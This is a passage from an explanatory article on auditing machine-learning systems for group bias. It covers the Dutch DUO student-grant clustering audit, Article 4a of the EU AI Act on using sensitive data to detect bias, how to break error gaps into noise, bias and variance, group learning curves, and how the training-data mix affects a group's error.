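4. Keep the division if both new clusters reach a minimum size. Otherwise, leave the original cluster whole.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no cluster is left to try or a set number of rounds is over.

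For categorical attributes, such as type of education, step 3 can use k-modes. In this method, a cluster's centre is the most common value of each attribute in the cluster, and a person's distance from the centre is the number of attributes on which the person differs from it.

Suppose a system flags 20% of 1,000 people. The algorithm first divides them into a cluster of 600, where the system flags 5%, and a cluster of 400, where it flags 42.5%. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no metric is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the proportion flagged. It is 0.22 in the first cluster and 0.49 in the second, so the algorithm divides the second cluster next. The algorithm uses the metric only to choose which cluster to divide. It then splits that cluster by similarity in recorded attributes, so a harmed group whose members differ in those attributes can remain spread over several clusters.

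*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) added a test on held-out data. The auditor assigns each person in that data to the cluster with the nearest centre, then compares each cluster's average metric with the average for everyone else, using a Bonferroni correction for the number of clusters. In the paper's simulations, both the held-out data and the correction reduced false alarms.

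### The Dutch student-grant audit

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, gave grants to students who lived away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, it used a simple rule to help decide whose address to check. The rule scored more than 350,000 students on their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' home.

Younger students and those who lived closer to their parents got more points. The rule made a small adjustment for mismatched age records, then multiplied the total by 1.2 for the lowest level of vocational education, 1.1 for higher vocational levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. A score of 60 or more meant "high risk". A student aged 21 or 22 who lived two to five kilometres from their parents had 65 points before multiplication. The multiplier raised that to 78 at the lowest vocational level, which was high risk, and lowered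 it to 52 at university, below the threshold.

The Dutch data protection authority found that these factors rested on "experience and common sense" without objective justification, according to DataGuidance. DUO selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022. Journalists then found that students with a migration background were involved in 98% of court cases over reclaimed grants, and that students won one case in four. The education minister stopped the risk profiles and switched to random checks, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*.

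DUO did not know students' migration backgrounds, so it asked Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, for counts. A student had a non-European migration background if they or at least one parent had been born outside Europe. Algorithm Audit used these counts in its original audit. Holstege and colleagues later tested whether clustering would have revealed the same problem without the counts.

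They analysed 298,882 students, 248,649 from 2014 and 50,233 from 2019. The metric was whether the rule rated a student high risk, so the audit tested demographic parity rather than error rates. DUO had established the truth for only 3,179 students, those it had reviewed by hand. The clustering left out students with an unknown risk score, for example because DUO did not know the distance to their parents. That left 214,599 students for 2014, who fell into three clusters:

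| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| Typical education | University only | Higher professional | More often vocational |
| Rated high risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Estimated non-European background | 10% | 17% | 41% |

Students in cluster 3 also lived closer to their parents than average and were more likely to be aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. In the 20% of the data held out for testing, the rule rated 49.5% of cluster 3 as high risk, compared with 14.0% of other students. The 2019 data produced two clusters. In one, the rule rated 46% of students as high risk, and an estimated 36% of all its students had a non-European background. In the other, the figures were 17% and an estimated 14%.

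In 2024 the minister apologised on behalf of the government for indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. The government set aside EUR 61 million for compensation.

### What the match proves

The clustering used the same three attributes as the rule. Students with similar education, age and distance get similar scores, so clusters formed from those attributes were almost bound to have different shares of high-risk students. The tiny p-values are therefore evidence of little more than the rule's use of those attributes. An auditor could have learned from the scoring table alone that vocational students who lived near their parents got high scores.

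Evidence from Statistics Netherlands shows that the students whom the rule rated high risk most often were also much more likely to have a non-European background. If background made no difference to the ratings within each cluster, the 2014 figures would imply that the rule rated about 28% of students with a non-European background as high risk, compared with 18% of others. Counts for every combination of the three attributes would give a better estimate and would not require clustering.

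The match suggests that clustering can give an auditor a useful question, in this case who the vocational students living near their parents are. Holstege and colleagues describe the tool as a starting point for human experts and accept that it cannot establish illegal discrimination. They tried it on a case where the disparity was already known, so the result does not show how often it would miss a harmed group or flag a cluster unrelated to any protected group. It may be more useful for a system with dozens of inputs, where nobody can read each input's effect from a table.

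The staff who made the final selection also contributed to the unequal checks. Students of non-European descent received more visits even when their risk scores were low, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). Clustering on the rule's scores could not have revealed the staff's contribution.

### What Article 4a allows

Sometimes an audit does need individual data on ethnicity or health. Article 4a of the EU's AI Act, added through the Digital Omnibus and in force since 27 July 2026, permits using such data to detect and correct bias. The earlier provision covered only providers, the organisations that develop a system, and only for high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers providers of other AI systems and models, and deployers, the organisations that use them. Providers of high-risk systems can rely on it now to prepare for their duties under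 Article 10, which start later.

The processing must be "strictly necessary". For providers of high-risk systems, this means necessary for the bias checks and corrections that Article 10 requires. For everyone else, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. In every case, the organisation must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
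- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, including by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

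The first condition could rule out collecting individual data in a case like the Dutch one, where aggregate counts were enough to reveal the disparity in scores. The fourth seems to prevent an organisation from giving the raw data to an outside auditor, who would have to work with results that do not reveal any individual's sensitive data.

The EU's two data protection bodies, the EDPB and the EDPS, supported the extension in principle but objected to parts of the draft in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). EU law generally prohibits processing sensitive data, and they feared that a broad exception would invite abuse. The draft required only that processing be "necessary" for high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for others. The two bodies asked lawmakers to restore the strict necessity standard, limit the exception to sufficiently serious risks, and give examples of systems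 outside the high-risk list that would justify it.

They also acknowledged the case for the extension. Undetected bias can harm far more people than those whose data an audit uses, and no list of high-risk systems can include every system that poses a substantial risk. The final text restores the strict necessity requirement, and its preamble cites tools that score applications for public permits or licences as an example. The text limits which kinds of bias qualify but sets no separate threshold for how serious the risk must be.

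Some privacy risks remain even when an organisation has a good reason to use the data. Osoba and colleagues warn that someone could identify individuals from supposedly aggregate results, or reuse a fairness dataset to discriminate, and that these harms fall hardest on the people the audit is meant to protect. The risks grow as an organisation holds more data and keeps it longer, which is a good argument for Article 4a's deletion rule. The GDPR still applies in full, and data protection authorities supervise the processing.

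Article 4a does not require organisations to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category, so they can still choose not to check. It also does not require anyone to state their ethnicity or religion, so the data an organisation collects may still come from a small, unrepresentative group.

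## Testing whether the data caused an error gap

The right repair for a confirmed error gap depends on its cause. Researchers often blame the data. In *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, 38% of the sources of bias that studies described concerned who was represented in the data, 21% the design of the algorithm, and 19% labels. These percentages show how often studies reported each source. An auditor has to run tests to learn how much of a particular gap a source caused.

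### Splitting a gap into noise, bias and variance

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* starts from a thought experiment in which a developer trains the same kind of model many times, each time on a different random sample of the same size. A group's expected error then has three parts. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictions from the available features would make. Bias, in this technical sense, is the error that arises because the models' average prediction differs from the best one. Variance is the error that arises because individual models differ from their average. The gap between groups A and B is the sum of three differences:

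gap = (noise in B − noise in A) + (bias in B − bias in A) + (variance in B − variance in A)

Suppose a hospital predicts how many days patients will stay and measures error as the squared difference in days. A certain kind of patient in group B stays 10 days on average, and individual stays have a variance of 4. Models trained on different samples predict 9 days on average, and their predictions have a variance of 3. The expected error is 8, with 4 from noise, (10 − 9)² = 1 from bias and 3 from variance. For similar patients in group A, noise is also 4, but bias is 0 and variance is 0.5, so the expected error is 4.5. The gap between the groups is 3.5, of which 2.5 comes from variance and 1 from bias.

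For yes-or-no predictions, a majority vote of the models replaces their average, and variance no longer always adds to the error. In cases where the majority is wrong, a model that disagrees with it is right, so variance reduces the error.

A difference in noise means the features carry less information about one group's outcomes, and measuring something new about people may help. A difference in bias means the type of model is too rigid to fit both groups, for example because it fits a straight line and one group's data follows a curve. A difference in variance often means there are too few examples of one group, especially if the model is flexible enough to fit chance patterns.

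Chen, Johansson and Sontag prove that when noise differs between groups, equalising the groups' errors with the same features requires adding bias or variance, which makes some predictions worse than they could be. One way to do this is to change some predictions at random, which they consider unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

The decomposition treats recorded outcomes as correct. If a random 10% of group B's labels are wrong, a model that predicts every true outcome will still appear to be wrong for 10% of group B, and this error will look like noise. A high noise estimate can therefore result from wrong labels as well as from missing features.

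### Which parts an auditor can estimate

Variance is the easiest part to estimate. The auditor draws many new training sets at random from the original one, with replacement, trains a model on each and compares the models' predictions for the same test people. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, did this with 101 models at a time. They measured self-consistency, the chance that two of the models agree about a person:

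self-consistency = 1 − 2 × flags × non-flags / (m × (m − 1))

where m is the number of models. If 80 of 101 models flag someone and 21 do not, self-consistency is 1 − 2 × 80 × 21 / (101 × 100) = 0.67. A value of about 0.5 means that the models are evenly split, so the decision depends on which sample the developer happened to use.

When Cooper and colleagues trained models on the COMPAS records, nearly a quarter of people had a self-consistency of about 0.5. The pattern was almost the same for white and non-white defendants, so variance was high but differed little between the groups. On census income data, predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

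Group error rates also varied widely between models, and most gaps became small when Cooper and colleagues combined many models. An auditor should therefore retrain a model several times before looking for the cause of a gap, in case the gap comes from one unlucky sample. That model's errors still affect the people it is used on, even if the average gap across many models is small.

Cooper and colleagues' finding that little unfairness remains needs some caution, because they appear to have calculated false negative rates by dividing the number of missed high earners by everyone in the group, rather than by the group's high earners. On the census data, they report rates of 5.3% for women and 11.6% for men. With the same type of model and data, Chen, Johansson and Sontag found 44.8% for women and 38.8% for men. About 10% of the women and 30% of the men are high earners, so dividing by everyone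 would turn Chen and colleagues' rates into about 4.5% and 11.6%, close to what Cooper and colleagues report. Dividing by everyone makes the rates much smaller and makes men appear worse off instead of women.

Noise is much harder to estimate. An auditor would need many people with identical features to see how often their outcomes differ, but few people in the census data match on all 105 features. Estimates therefore rest on assumptions about the data, and different assumptions can give incompatible answers. For men in the census data, the noise estimate was between 10% and 19% with one method and between 0.1% and 4% with another.

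Bias is hard to estimate for the same reason, since it depends on the best possible predictions, which nobody knows. But an auditor can estimate how bias changes from one model to another, because noise stays the same as long as the features do. Suppose a simple model has a gap of 12 in squared error and a flexible one has a gap of 7, and the auditor finds by retraining them that variance accounts for 1 of the first gap and 3 of the second. Subtracting variance leaves 11 and 4, so the difference in bias is 7 smaller for the flexible model. The remaining 4 could be bias, noise or both.

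### Group learning curves

An auditor can also ask directly whether more data would help. A group learning curve shows how a group's error falls as the number of training examples grows. For many types of model, it roughly follows

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of examples from the group, α and β describe how the error falls, and δ is the floor. The floor consists of noise and any bias that would remain with unlimited data.

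Suppose each group's error is 2/√n, where n is the number of examples from that group, plus a floor of 5% for group A and 15% for group B, and the dataset has 10,000 examples from A and 400 from B.

| Examples from A | Examples from B | Error for A | Error for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 400 | 7% | 25% | 18 points |
| 10,000 | 1,600 | 7% | 20% | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 7% | 17% | 10 points |
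| 400 | 400 | 15% | 25% | 10 points |

Increasing B's data to 10,000 examples removes 8 points of the gap. The other 10 points are the difference between the two groups' floors, and they would remain no matter how much data of the same kind the developer added for both groups.

The last row shows a way to get the same answer without new data. Training on only 400 examples from A leaves a gap of 10 points. This method works only if the two curves fall at the same rate and each group's error depends only on its own examples. In practice, a model often learns about one group from the other's examples. When Chen, Johansson and Sontag trained a separate model for each group, errors rose in both groups.

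To draw the curves, the auditor trains the model on random subsets of several sizes, tests each version on people held out from training, and averages over many repetitions (Chen, Johansson and Sontag used 50). The floor is hard to estimate. With 400 examples from B, the auditor might measure errors of 35%, 29.1% and 25% at 100, 200 and 400 examples, as the formula predicts. But a curve with no floor, which falls more slowly, would give 35%, 29.6% and 25%. No realistic test could distinguish the two curves, yet at 10,000 examples the error would be 17% on the first and about 11% on the second. An audit should therefore report the range of floors that fit the data about equally well. Chen, Johansson and Sontag had similar trouble on simulated data, where they knew the true noise.

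### Income, intensive care and book reviews

They then applied the method to three real datasets, and the results were different each time.

The income data covers 32,561 Americans, and the model did not use their sex. It failed to identify high-earning women more often than high-earning men, and it wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1% of lower-earning men and 3.3% of lower-earning women. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false negative rates by 40%. According to the fitted curves, unlimited data would reduce that gap to about 4 points, from 6 with the full dataset. The gap in false positive rates would stay at about 8 points, so more data of the same kind would barely reduce it.

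Among people in executive and managerial jobs, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In other jobs, the figures were much closer, at 54.3% and 46.1%. Chen, Johansson and Sontag suggest that the features may explain managers' pay better for men, in which case recording the kind of managerial job could help.

In the second experiment, a model used the notes from 25,879 patients' first 48 hours in intensive care to predict who would die in hospital. White patients made up 71% of the dataset, but the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up about 3%, so the number of examples cannot explain the whole pattern. Death rates cannot explain it either, because Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%), yet the model's error rates for the two groups were very different. Death rates may still matter for the group labelled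 "other", which had the highest death rate (18.4%) and the highest error rate.

The gaps were especially large for cancer patients, with error rates from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for patients in the "other" group. The dataset has only 832 Hispanic patients in total, so the figure for those with cancer is uncertain. The learning curves suggested that adding more patients would not reliably reduce these error rates, so Chen, Johansson and Sontag recommended adding features such as laboratory results and a more detailed history.

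The third experiment predicted readers' ratings from 13,244 book reviews, of which 18% were of books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. The fitted floors were almost equal, at 0.0013 and 0.0011, which suggests that the features are about equally informative for both groups. The researchers then kept 1,939 reviews of men's books and increased the number of reviews of women's books from a tenth as many to an equal number. The error for women's books fell far below the error for men's, so a shortage of examples is a convincing explanation for the original gap.

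The floors are hard to believe because they imply that a model with enough data could work out almost the exact rating from the text. Two readers can surely write much the same review and give different ratings. The experiment that added reviews is better evidence than the extrapolated curve, though it used a different type of model.

A group's small share of the data is not enough to show that more examples would help it. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) examined which groups gained most from a larger share of the training data. Neither a group's initial share nor the model's initial accuracy on it consistently predicted how much the group gained.

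### When the best possible model still has a gap

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, consider a model fitted perfectly to unlimited data, which gives each person exactly the average risk of people with the same features. They show that even this model will usually perform differently across groups when their populations differ, and that the performance gaps follow from those population differences.

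| | What differs between the groups | Does adding group membership as a feature help? | What explains the ideal model's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Their features, although the same features mean the same risk | No | Features |
| Outcome shift | The risk of people with the same features | Yes | Neither features nor outcomes alone |
| Label shift | The base rate, although the outcome looks the same in the features | Yes | Outcomes, if the model does not use the group |
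| Presentation shift | How the same outcome looks in the features | Yes | Neither features nor outcomes alone |

Suppose scans are either clear or blurred, and the ideal model is wrong on 10% of clear scans and 40% of blurred ones, regardless of the patient's group. If 20% of group A's scans and 60% of group B's are blurred, the error rate is 16% for A and 28% for B. This gap comes from covariate shift, and adding the patient's group to the features would not change it. The diabetes test described earlier is an example of outcome shift, because the same reading implies a different risk in different groups.

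The two clinics in the first section fit label shift. The system missed 20% of ill patients and flagged 10% of healthy ones at both, but its overall error rate was 11% where 10% of patients were ill and 15% where half were. Under label shift, any model that does not use the group has equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. But its scores are miscalibrated, because the same score corresponds to a higher risk at the clinic where half the patients were ill. If the developer corrects this by adding the clinic as a feature, the error rates will generally become unequal.

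*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters when base rates vary. It reports a search for groups on which a model for detecting enlarged hearts did badly. Across the groups, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% and base rates from 8% to 61%. Of 17 groups, 8 had significantly different accuracy from other patients, and 6 had a significantly different share of missed cases. Only one differed significantly in AUC, which is the chance that a random ill patient scores higher than a random healthy one and does not depend on the base rate. In many of these groups, the model may therefore rank patients well enough but use an unsuitable threshold, although differences in AUC are also hard to detect in small groups.

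*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives breast cancer as an example of presentation shift. The disease looks different in men and women because of breast density, so it may be harder to detect in one sex, even for the ideal model.

Selection into the dataset can distort all these cases. If selection depends only on people's features or group, the ideal model that uses both is still correct for the wider population. If it depends on both outcome and group, the model can be wrong for one group without any sign of it in the data. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people with the same features, of whom 20% are ill. The dataset includes everyone except half of B's ill members. B then has 100 ill people out of 900 in the data, so the model estimates B's risk at 11% instead of 20%. The model would appear perfectly calibrated when tested on the same dataset.

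### Comparing like with like

To find out what explains a gap, Pfohl and colleagues compare a group with the whole population, reweighted to have the group's mix of features. Each person's weight is proportional to the probability that someone with the same features belongs to the group. The auditor then subtracts the reweighted population's error rate from the group's.

In the scan example, suppose A has 900 patients and B has 100. B supplied 40 of the 760 clear scans (5.3%) and 60 of the 240 blurred ones (25%), so each blurred scan is weighted 4.75 times as heavily as a clear one. The weighted population has the same mix of scans as B, 40% clear and 60% blurred. Its error rate is 28%, the same as B's, so image quality explains the whole gap.

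Now suppose the model errs on 20% of B's clear scans instead of 10%. B's error rate rises to 32%, while the weighted population's rises only to 28.2%. The remaining gap of 3.8 points shows that B's patients get worse results than other patients whose scans are of the same quality.

The auditor can match people on the true outcome in the same way, or on the model's risk score. Matching on the score tests whether a given score corresponds to the same actual risk in every group. A useless model can pass this test. For example, if a model gives everyone their group's average risk, its scores are calibrated, but it cannot distinguish ill people from healthy ones within a group.

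Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on census records from California. When a model predicted who earned more than $50,000, matching on features explained much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups. When it predicted which low-income people had public health insurance, the features generally did not explain the differences, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. People with similar features therefore had different chances of having public insurance, depending on their group.

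Matching cannot show that an error was unavoidable. If the training data had few blurred scans, a model might err on 60% of them when a better model would err on 40%. The error rate on blurred scans would be the same for both groups, so the gap would still disappear after matching on image quality, even though training on more blurred scans could narrow the gap. Matching on features is also uninformative when those features nearly identify a person's group, because hardly anyone outside the group is similar enough to compare.

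### A dispute over chest X-rays

These problems all arose in a dispute over *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, a 2021 study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues. They trained models on three collections of chest X-rays and found that the models more often wrongly labelled patients from historically underserved groups as having no disease. They concluded that the models showed systematic underdiagnosis and might amplify it.

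In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) responded that the study could not separate three possible causes: the groups differed in size and age, diseases were more common in some groups than in others, and doctors might have missed more disease in some groups. In one collection, 21% of Black women under 40 had the label "no finding", compared with 9% of those over 40. With a single threshold for everyone, such differences can produce more false "no finding" results among the young even if every label is correct. In another letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) also objected to the study's treatment of confounders.

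Wrong labels could reverse the result. Suppose group B has 100 ill patients, and doctors recorded 30 of them as healthy because they overlooked a particular pattern. A model that reproduces the doctors' labels misses those 30 patients but gets a perfect score on the 100. A fairer model that detects the disease in all 100 scores worse, because the test counts 30 of its correct diagnoses as false alarms. The study drew its test data from the same collections as its training data, so both could contain the same wrong labels.

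Bernhardt and colleagues do not claim that the models were fair. They consider the argument that the cause of a gap is irrelevant to patients who go untreated, and reply that biased labels may prevent an auditor from telling whether a model is unfair at all. The cause also determines the remedy. Reweighting the data or changing thresholds can correct for differences in age or disease frequency, but if labels follow different standards in different groups, someone has to relabel the images.

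### Can an adjustment explain away an injustice?

Suppose group B's patients get a wrong result 28% of the time, compared with 16% for A, because the hospitals that serve B get less funding and have old machines that produce blurred scans. An auditor who matches the groups on image quality could conclude that the model treats everyone alike, even though B's patients still get more wrong results. Matching on income in a lending model or on earlier arrests in a reoffending model raises the same problem, since both can reflect past discrimination. An auditor who matches on enough variables of this kind may be able to make almost any gap disappear.

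The best reply is that explaining a gap does not justify it. Pfohl and colleagues recommend using the matched comparison alongside the ordinary one. The ordinary gap shows how much worse off a group is, and the matched gap helps identify a fix, which here means better scanners or more blurred scans in the training data. They also warn that their analysis assumes accurate predictions for every group serve fairness, which is not always true.

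Someone still has to decide which differences are legitimate. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes causal definitions of fairness that explicitly require this decision. These definitions divide the paths by which group membership can influence a prediction into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and limit only the effects along the unacceptable paths.

Nobody can make that decision from the data alone. Jones and colleagues compare two datasets in which a disease is recorded more often in one group. In the first, older people have more Alzheimer's disease, which a model should take into account. In the second, the recorded rate of skin cancer varies by race because some patients could not get to a dermatologist. No statistical test on the data can distinguish these causes, so none can show which pattern is unfair.

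One proposed checklist asks the auditor to imagine an unbiased setting and consider whether the difference between groups would still exist there. This is useful, but the answer depends on what the auditor considers unbiased. The checklist also asks whether the difference is likely to persist when the system is in use. Unequal access to doctors may persist for decades, so an auditor who relied on that question alone would count a lasting injustice as fair. For this reason, the checklist also asks whether there is a known biological mechanism and whether a medical ethicist would accept the use of the information. Auditors should publish the error gap before and after matching, and give a reason for every variable they matched on.

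### Finding the cause step by step

The auditor should check labels and selection first, because faults in either can make learning curves and matched comparisons misleading. In this table, B is the group with more errors.

| Result | Likely cause | Experiment to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts disagree with the recorded labels more often in one group | Labels | Relabel data from both groups, then retrain and retest |
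| Scores are accurate in the dataset but not in a random sample of the people the system serves | Selection | Add a random sample of those people to the training data |
| B's error is still falling as its data grows, and retrained models often disagree about B | Sample size | Remove some of B's examples, then add new ones |
| B's error has levelled off, but another type of model narrows the gap | Model | Change the model and keep the data fixed |
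| B's error has levelled off, and no model narrows the gap | Features | Measure something new about people in both groups |

Relabelling works best in two stages. The auditor first corrects the test labels and recalculates the gap without changing the model. If the gap shrinks, part of it came from errors in the test labels. The auditor then corrects the training labels, retrains the model and tests it on the corrected test data. Any further reduction is evidence that bad training labels were harming the group with the higher error rate.

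The labels used to set the threshold need correcting too. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) added wrong labels to one group of mammograms at a time. The groups' results differed depending on whether the threshold was chosen with clean or biased labels. If relabelling the whole training set is too expensive, the auditor can remove the examples with the least reliable labels. The auditor should also train a comparison model after removing examples at random instead, matching the number removed from each group, because a smaller training set can itself increase errors.

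To test for selection, the auditor needs outcomes for people who would not normally enter the dataset. In the example where half of B's ill members were missing, a random sample of B would show a risk of 20%, but the model predicts 11%. Adding a few people from the random sample to the training data may not change the model much, so the auditor may need to give them extra weight or retrain on the random sample alone.

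Removing examples is a cheaper way to test the effect of sample size than collecting more. In the learning-curve example, cutting B from 400 examples to 100 should raise its error from 25% to 35%. If the error hardly changes, a shortage of examples is an unlikely cause of the gap. If it rises as expected, the developer can add 1,200 examples to the original 400, which should lower B's error to 20%. By the formula for comparing two error rates, detecting that improvement takes about 1,090 test members of B for each model, or usually fewer if both models are tested on the same people.

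The new examples should be the only change, and the auditor should repeat the experiment with different random samples, as Larrazabal and colleagues did with chest X-rays. Training another model with 1,200 extra examples from A also helps. If B improves just as much, the model was short of data in general. A developer who can choose how much data to collect from each group needs to estimate how the whole training mix affects errors.

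To test whether missing features contributed to the gap, the auditor can run a pilot before paying to measure everyone. In the intensive-care example, the auditor could add laboratory results for some cancer patients from each group, then train models on those patients with and without the results. If B's error falls more than A's, missing information was part of the cause. If the added features don't narrow the gap, the auditor can't conclude that it is unavoidable, because a different feature might.

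Sometimes a gap appears only after a system moves to a new hospital or has been in use for a while. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents SHIFT, a test for such gaps. It first checks whether any sufficiently large group has lost an unacceptable amount of accuracy because its features changed or because the link between features and outcomes changed. It then tests which variables could explain the loss.

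An auditor should keep testing after confirming one cause, because several can be present at once, as in some of Roy and colleagues' simulations. The auditor should start each experiment from the same original model to see how much of the gap each change removes. These reductions may not add up to the whole gap. For instance, adding examples with bad labels may achieve nothing until the labels are corrected, and then help a great deal, so the auditor should also test the most promising repairs together.

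## Predicting whether changing the training mix will help

A developer who knows that a group has too few training examples must still decide how many to add and whether to include fewer from other groups. Researchers call each group's share of a training set its allocation. Because new data is expensive, it helps to predict the effect of changing the allocation.

### A formula for the best mix

In 2021, Rolf and colleagues proposed this model of a group's error:

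error for group g = σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of examples from the group and n is the total. The first term covers what a model can learn only from the group's own members, the second covers what it can learn from anyone, and δ is the floor. The second term distinguishes this model from the learning curves in the previous section. If group membership is irrelevant to the task, σ is zero and every mix is equally good.

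To minimise average error across the population, each group's share of the training set should be proportional to

(γ × σ²)^(1/(p + 1))

where γ is the group's share of the population. Suppose group A is 90% of the population and group B is 10%, σ is the same for both, and p is 1. The shares are then proportional to √0.9 = 0.949 and √0.1 = 0.316, so B should make up 0.316 / (0.949 + 0.316) = 25% of the training set.

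The table shows why, for 1,000 examples and σ² = 20. It gives only the first term of the formula, since the other two do not depend on the mix.

| Share of examples from B | Error for A | Error for B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| 25% | 2.7% | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

When group B has only 100 examples, one more example from B lowers the average error nine times as much as one more from group A, even though B is a small part of the population. When B makes up 25% of the training data, one more example from either group lowers the average error by the same amount. An even split makes the groups' errors equal, but the average error is no better than with a proportional sample.

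B's best share depends on p and σ². It drops to 19% if p is 0.5, and rises to 40% if p is 1 but σ² is four times as large for B.

### How well the formula fits

Rolf and colleagues tested the idea on photographs of animals and vehicles, skin lesions, book reviews, online-course records and census incomes. They kept the size of each training set fixed and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. Average error changed little across the middle of the range, while the errors of individual groups often changed considerably. A developer can therefore sometimes greatly reduce one group's errors with almost no increase in average error. Average error rose sharply only towards the extremes, for example when less than 20% of the skin images came from patients aged 55 and over.

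One result contradicts the formula's implication that extra data from any group never hurts. The skin images came from several studies, and the largest contained only benign lesions. Leaving that study out removed 44% of the training images, yet the model's AUC on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

The fitted exponents ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54, well below the exponent of 1 in the example. They often differed between groups in the same dataset, whereas the rule for the best mix assumes a single exponent. With an exponent of 0.2, the rule would give group B only 14% of the training set, not far above its share of the population.

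The fits were also unstable. Rolf and colleagues took a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each of two book genres, fitted the curves, and chose the mix that should minimise the higher of the two genres' errors. On average, this did better than an even split or a proportional sample. But over ten repetitions, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new dataset of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for one of 40,000. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* reports a similar problem with chest X-rays, where the estimate of σ for male patients was 278 with a standard deviation of 647. The formula gives good reason to over-represent small groups in some cases, but developers cannot reliably estimate by how much from a pilot of this size.

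### When the mix hardly matters

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (December 2025) examines the simpler question of whether a group's share of the training data affects its results at all. The researchers used chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and a set of coloured digits. For each attribute, they trained a model on a random sample, then trained it further on mixes containing from 0% to 100% of one group, in steps of 10 points, with the total amount of data fixed. They then fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy against its share. The slopes ranged from 0 to about 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy rises by 14 percentage points as the group's share goes from 0% to 100%.

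These are some of the slopes when the second round of training could change the whole model, in percentage points and averaged over the two groups that each attribute defines:

| Chest X-rays | | Skin images | | Online comments | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of view | 3.4 | Source of the image | 12.9 | Mentions sexual orientation | 9.4 |
| Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 | Place on the body | 8.2 | Mentions race | 3.7 |
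| Age | 0.9 | Sex | 5.8 | Mentions religion | 3.1 |
| Sex | 0.4 | Age | 4.9 | Mentions gender | 2.3 |
| Race | −0.3 | Random groups | −1.0 | Random groups | 0.8 |

Sex and race made almost no difference on the X-rays, but sex and age mattered on the skin images, so a developer cannot assume that a result from one task will hold for another.

The X-ray result seems to conflict with Larrazabal and colleagues' finding that models did worse on a sex that was scarce in the training data. Part of the explanation may be that the first round of training in the newer study included both sexes, even when the second included no women. The newer study also looked for only one condition, fluid around the lungs, while Larrazabal and colleagues covered 14. Training models from scratch on each mix produced effects up to ten times as large as retraining only the final layer. A small slope for a model already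 trained on a group is therefore poor evidence that the group's data was unnecessary.

The slopes were also about twice as steep near the ends of the range as across the full range, so the first few examples of a group may matter even if raising its share from 30% to 50% does not.

Three common explanations did not consistently predict which groups would benefit. A group's rarity in the first round of training was not significantly correlated with its sensitivity on any of the three real datasets. The model's initial accuracy on a group was significantly correlated with sensitivity on the X-rays and comments, and the balance of positive and negative labels was significantly correlated with it only on the comments. None of the three correlations was significant on the skin images, but that dataset had only ten groups, so the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

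### How differently a model represents the groups

The researchers propose another explanation, the latent separation hypothesis. It concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers from which a neural network's final layer makes its predictions. If ill men and ill women have similar embeddings, and healthy men and healthy women do too, a rule that the final layer learns from men will also work for women. If the model represents the two sexes very differently, it needs examples of both.

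In the coloured-digits experiment, the task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the digits were grouped either by colour (red or green) or by value (below or above the middle of the range). All the groups were equally common and had the same initial accuracy and balance of labels, so none of the three usual explanations predicted a difference. The model represented red and green digits almost alike and could classify one colour after training on the other. The embeddings of low and high digits were about twice as far apart as those of red and green digits, and accuracy on either the low or the high group dropped sharply when that group was missing from training.

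A theorem supports part of the hypothesis. Take two models that produce the same embeddings but whose final layers learned from different mixes. For each group,

|accuracy₁(group) − accuracy₂(group)| ≤ 2ε + |accuracy₁(overall) − accuracy₂(overall)|

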